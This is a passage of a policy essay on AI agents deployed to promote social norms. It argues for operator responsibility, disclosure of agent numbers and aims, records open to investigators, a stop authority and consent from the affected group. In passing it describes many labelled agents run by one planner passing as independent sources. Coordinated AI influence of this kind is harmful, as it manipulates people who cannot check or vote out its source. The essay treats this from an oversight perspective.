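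The people a company influences usually can't vote it out, and the company may profit from the norm it promotes. At a minimum, it should disclose what it stands to gain and let outsiders check that it behaves the same way in private. A company that doesn't believe in its own example also has a lot to lose if people find out, as the insincere solar ambassadors in Kraft-Todd and colleagues' experiment did.

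Responsibility for an AI system has to rest with the people or organisation running it. Besides labelling each agent as artificial, the operator should disclose how many agents it has in the group and what norm they are promoting, and keep records that an investigator can examine. With labels alone, 20 agents may look like 20 independent sources even though one planner controls them all. The law doesn't necessarily require any of this. A California law that took effect in 2019, for example, banned using disguised bots to sell things or influence votes, but not to spread a habit such as recycling.

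Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agents. But stopping them may not undo the change if the new convention is as hard to reverse as some of those Flint and colleagues studied, so the planner should get the group's agreement before the agents start.
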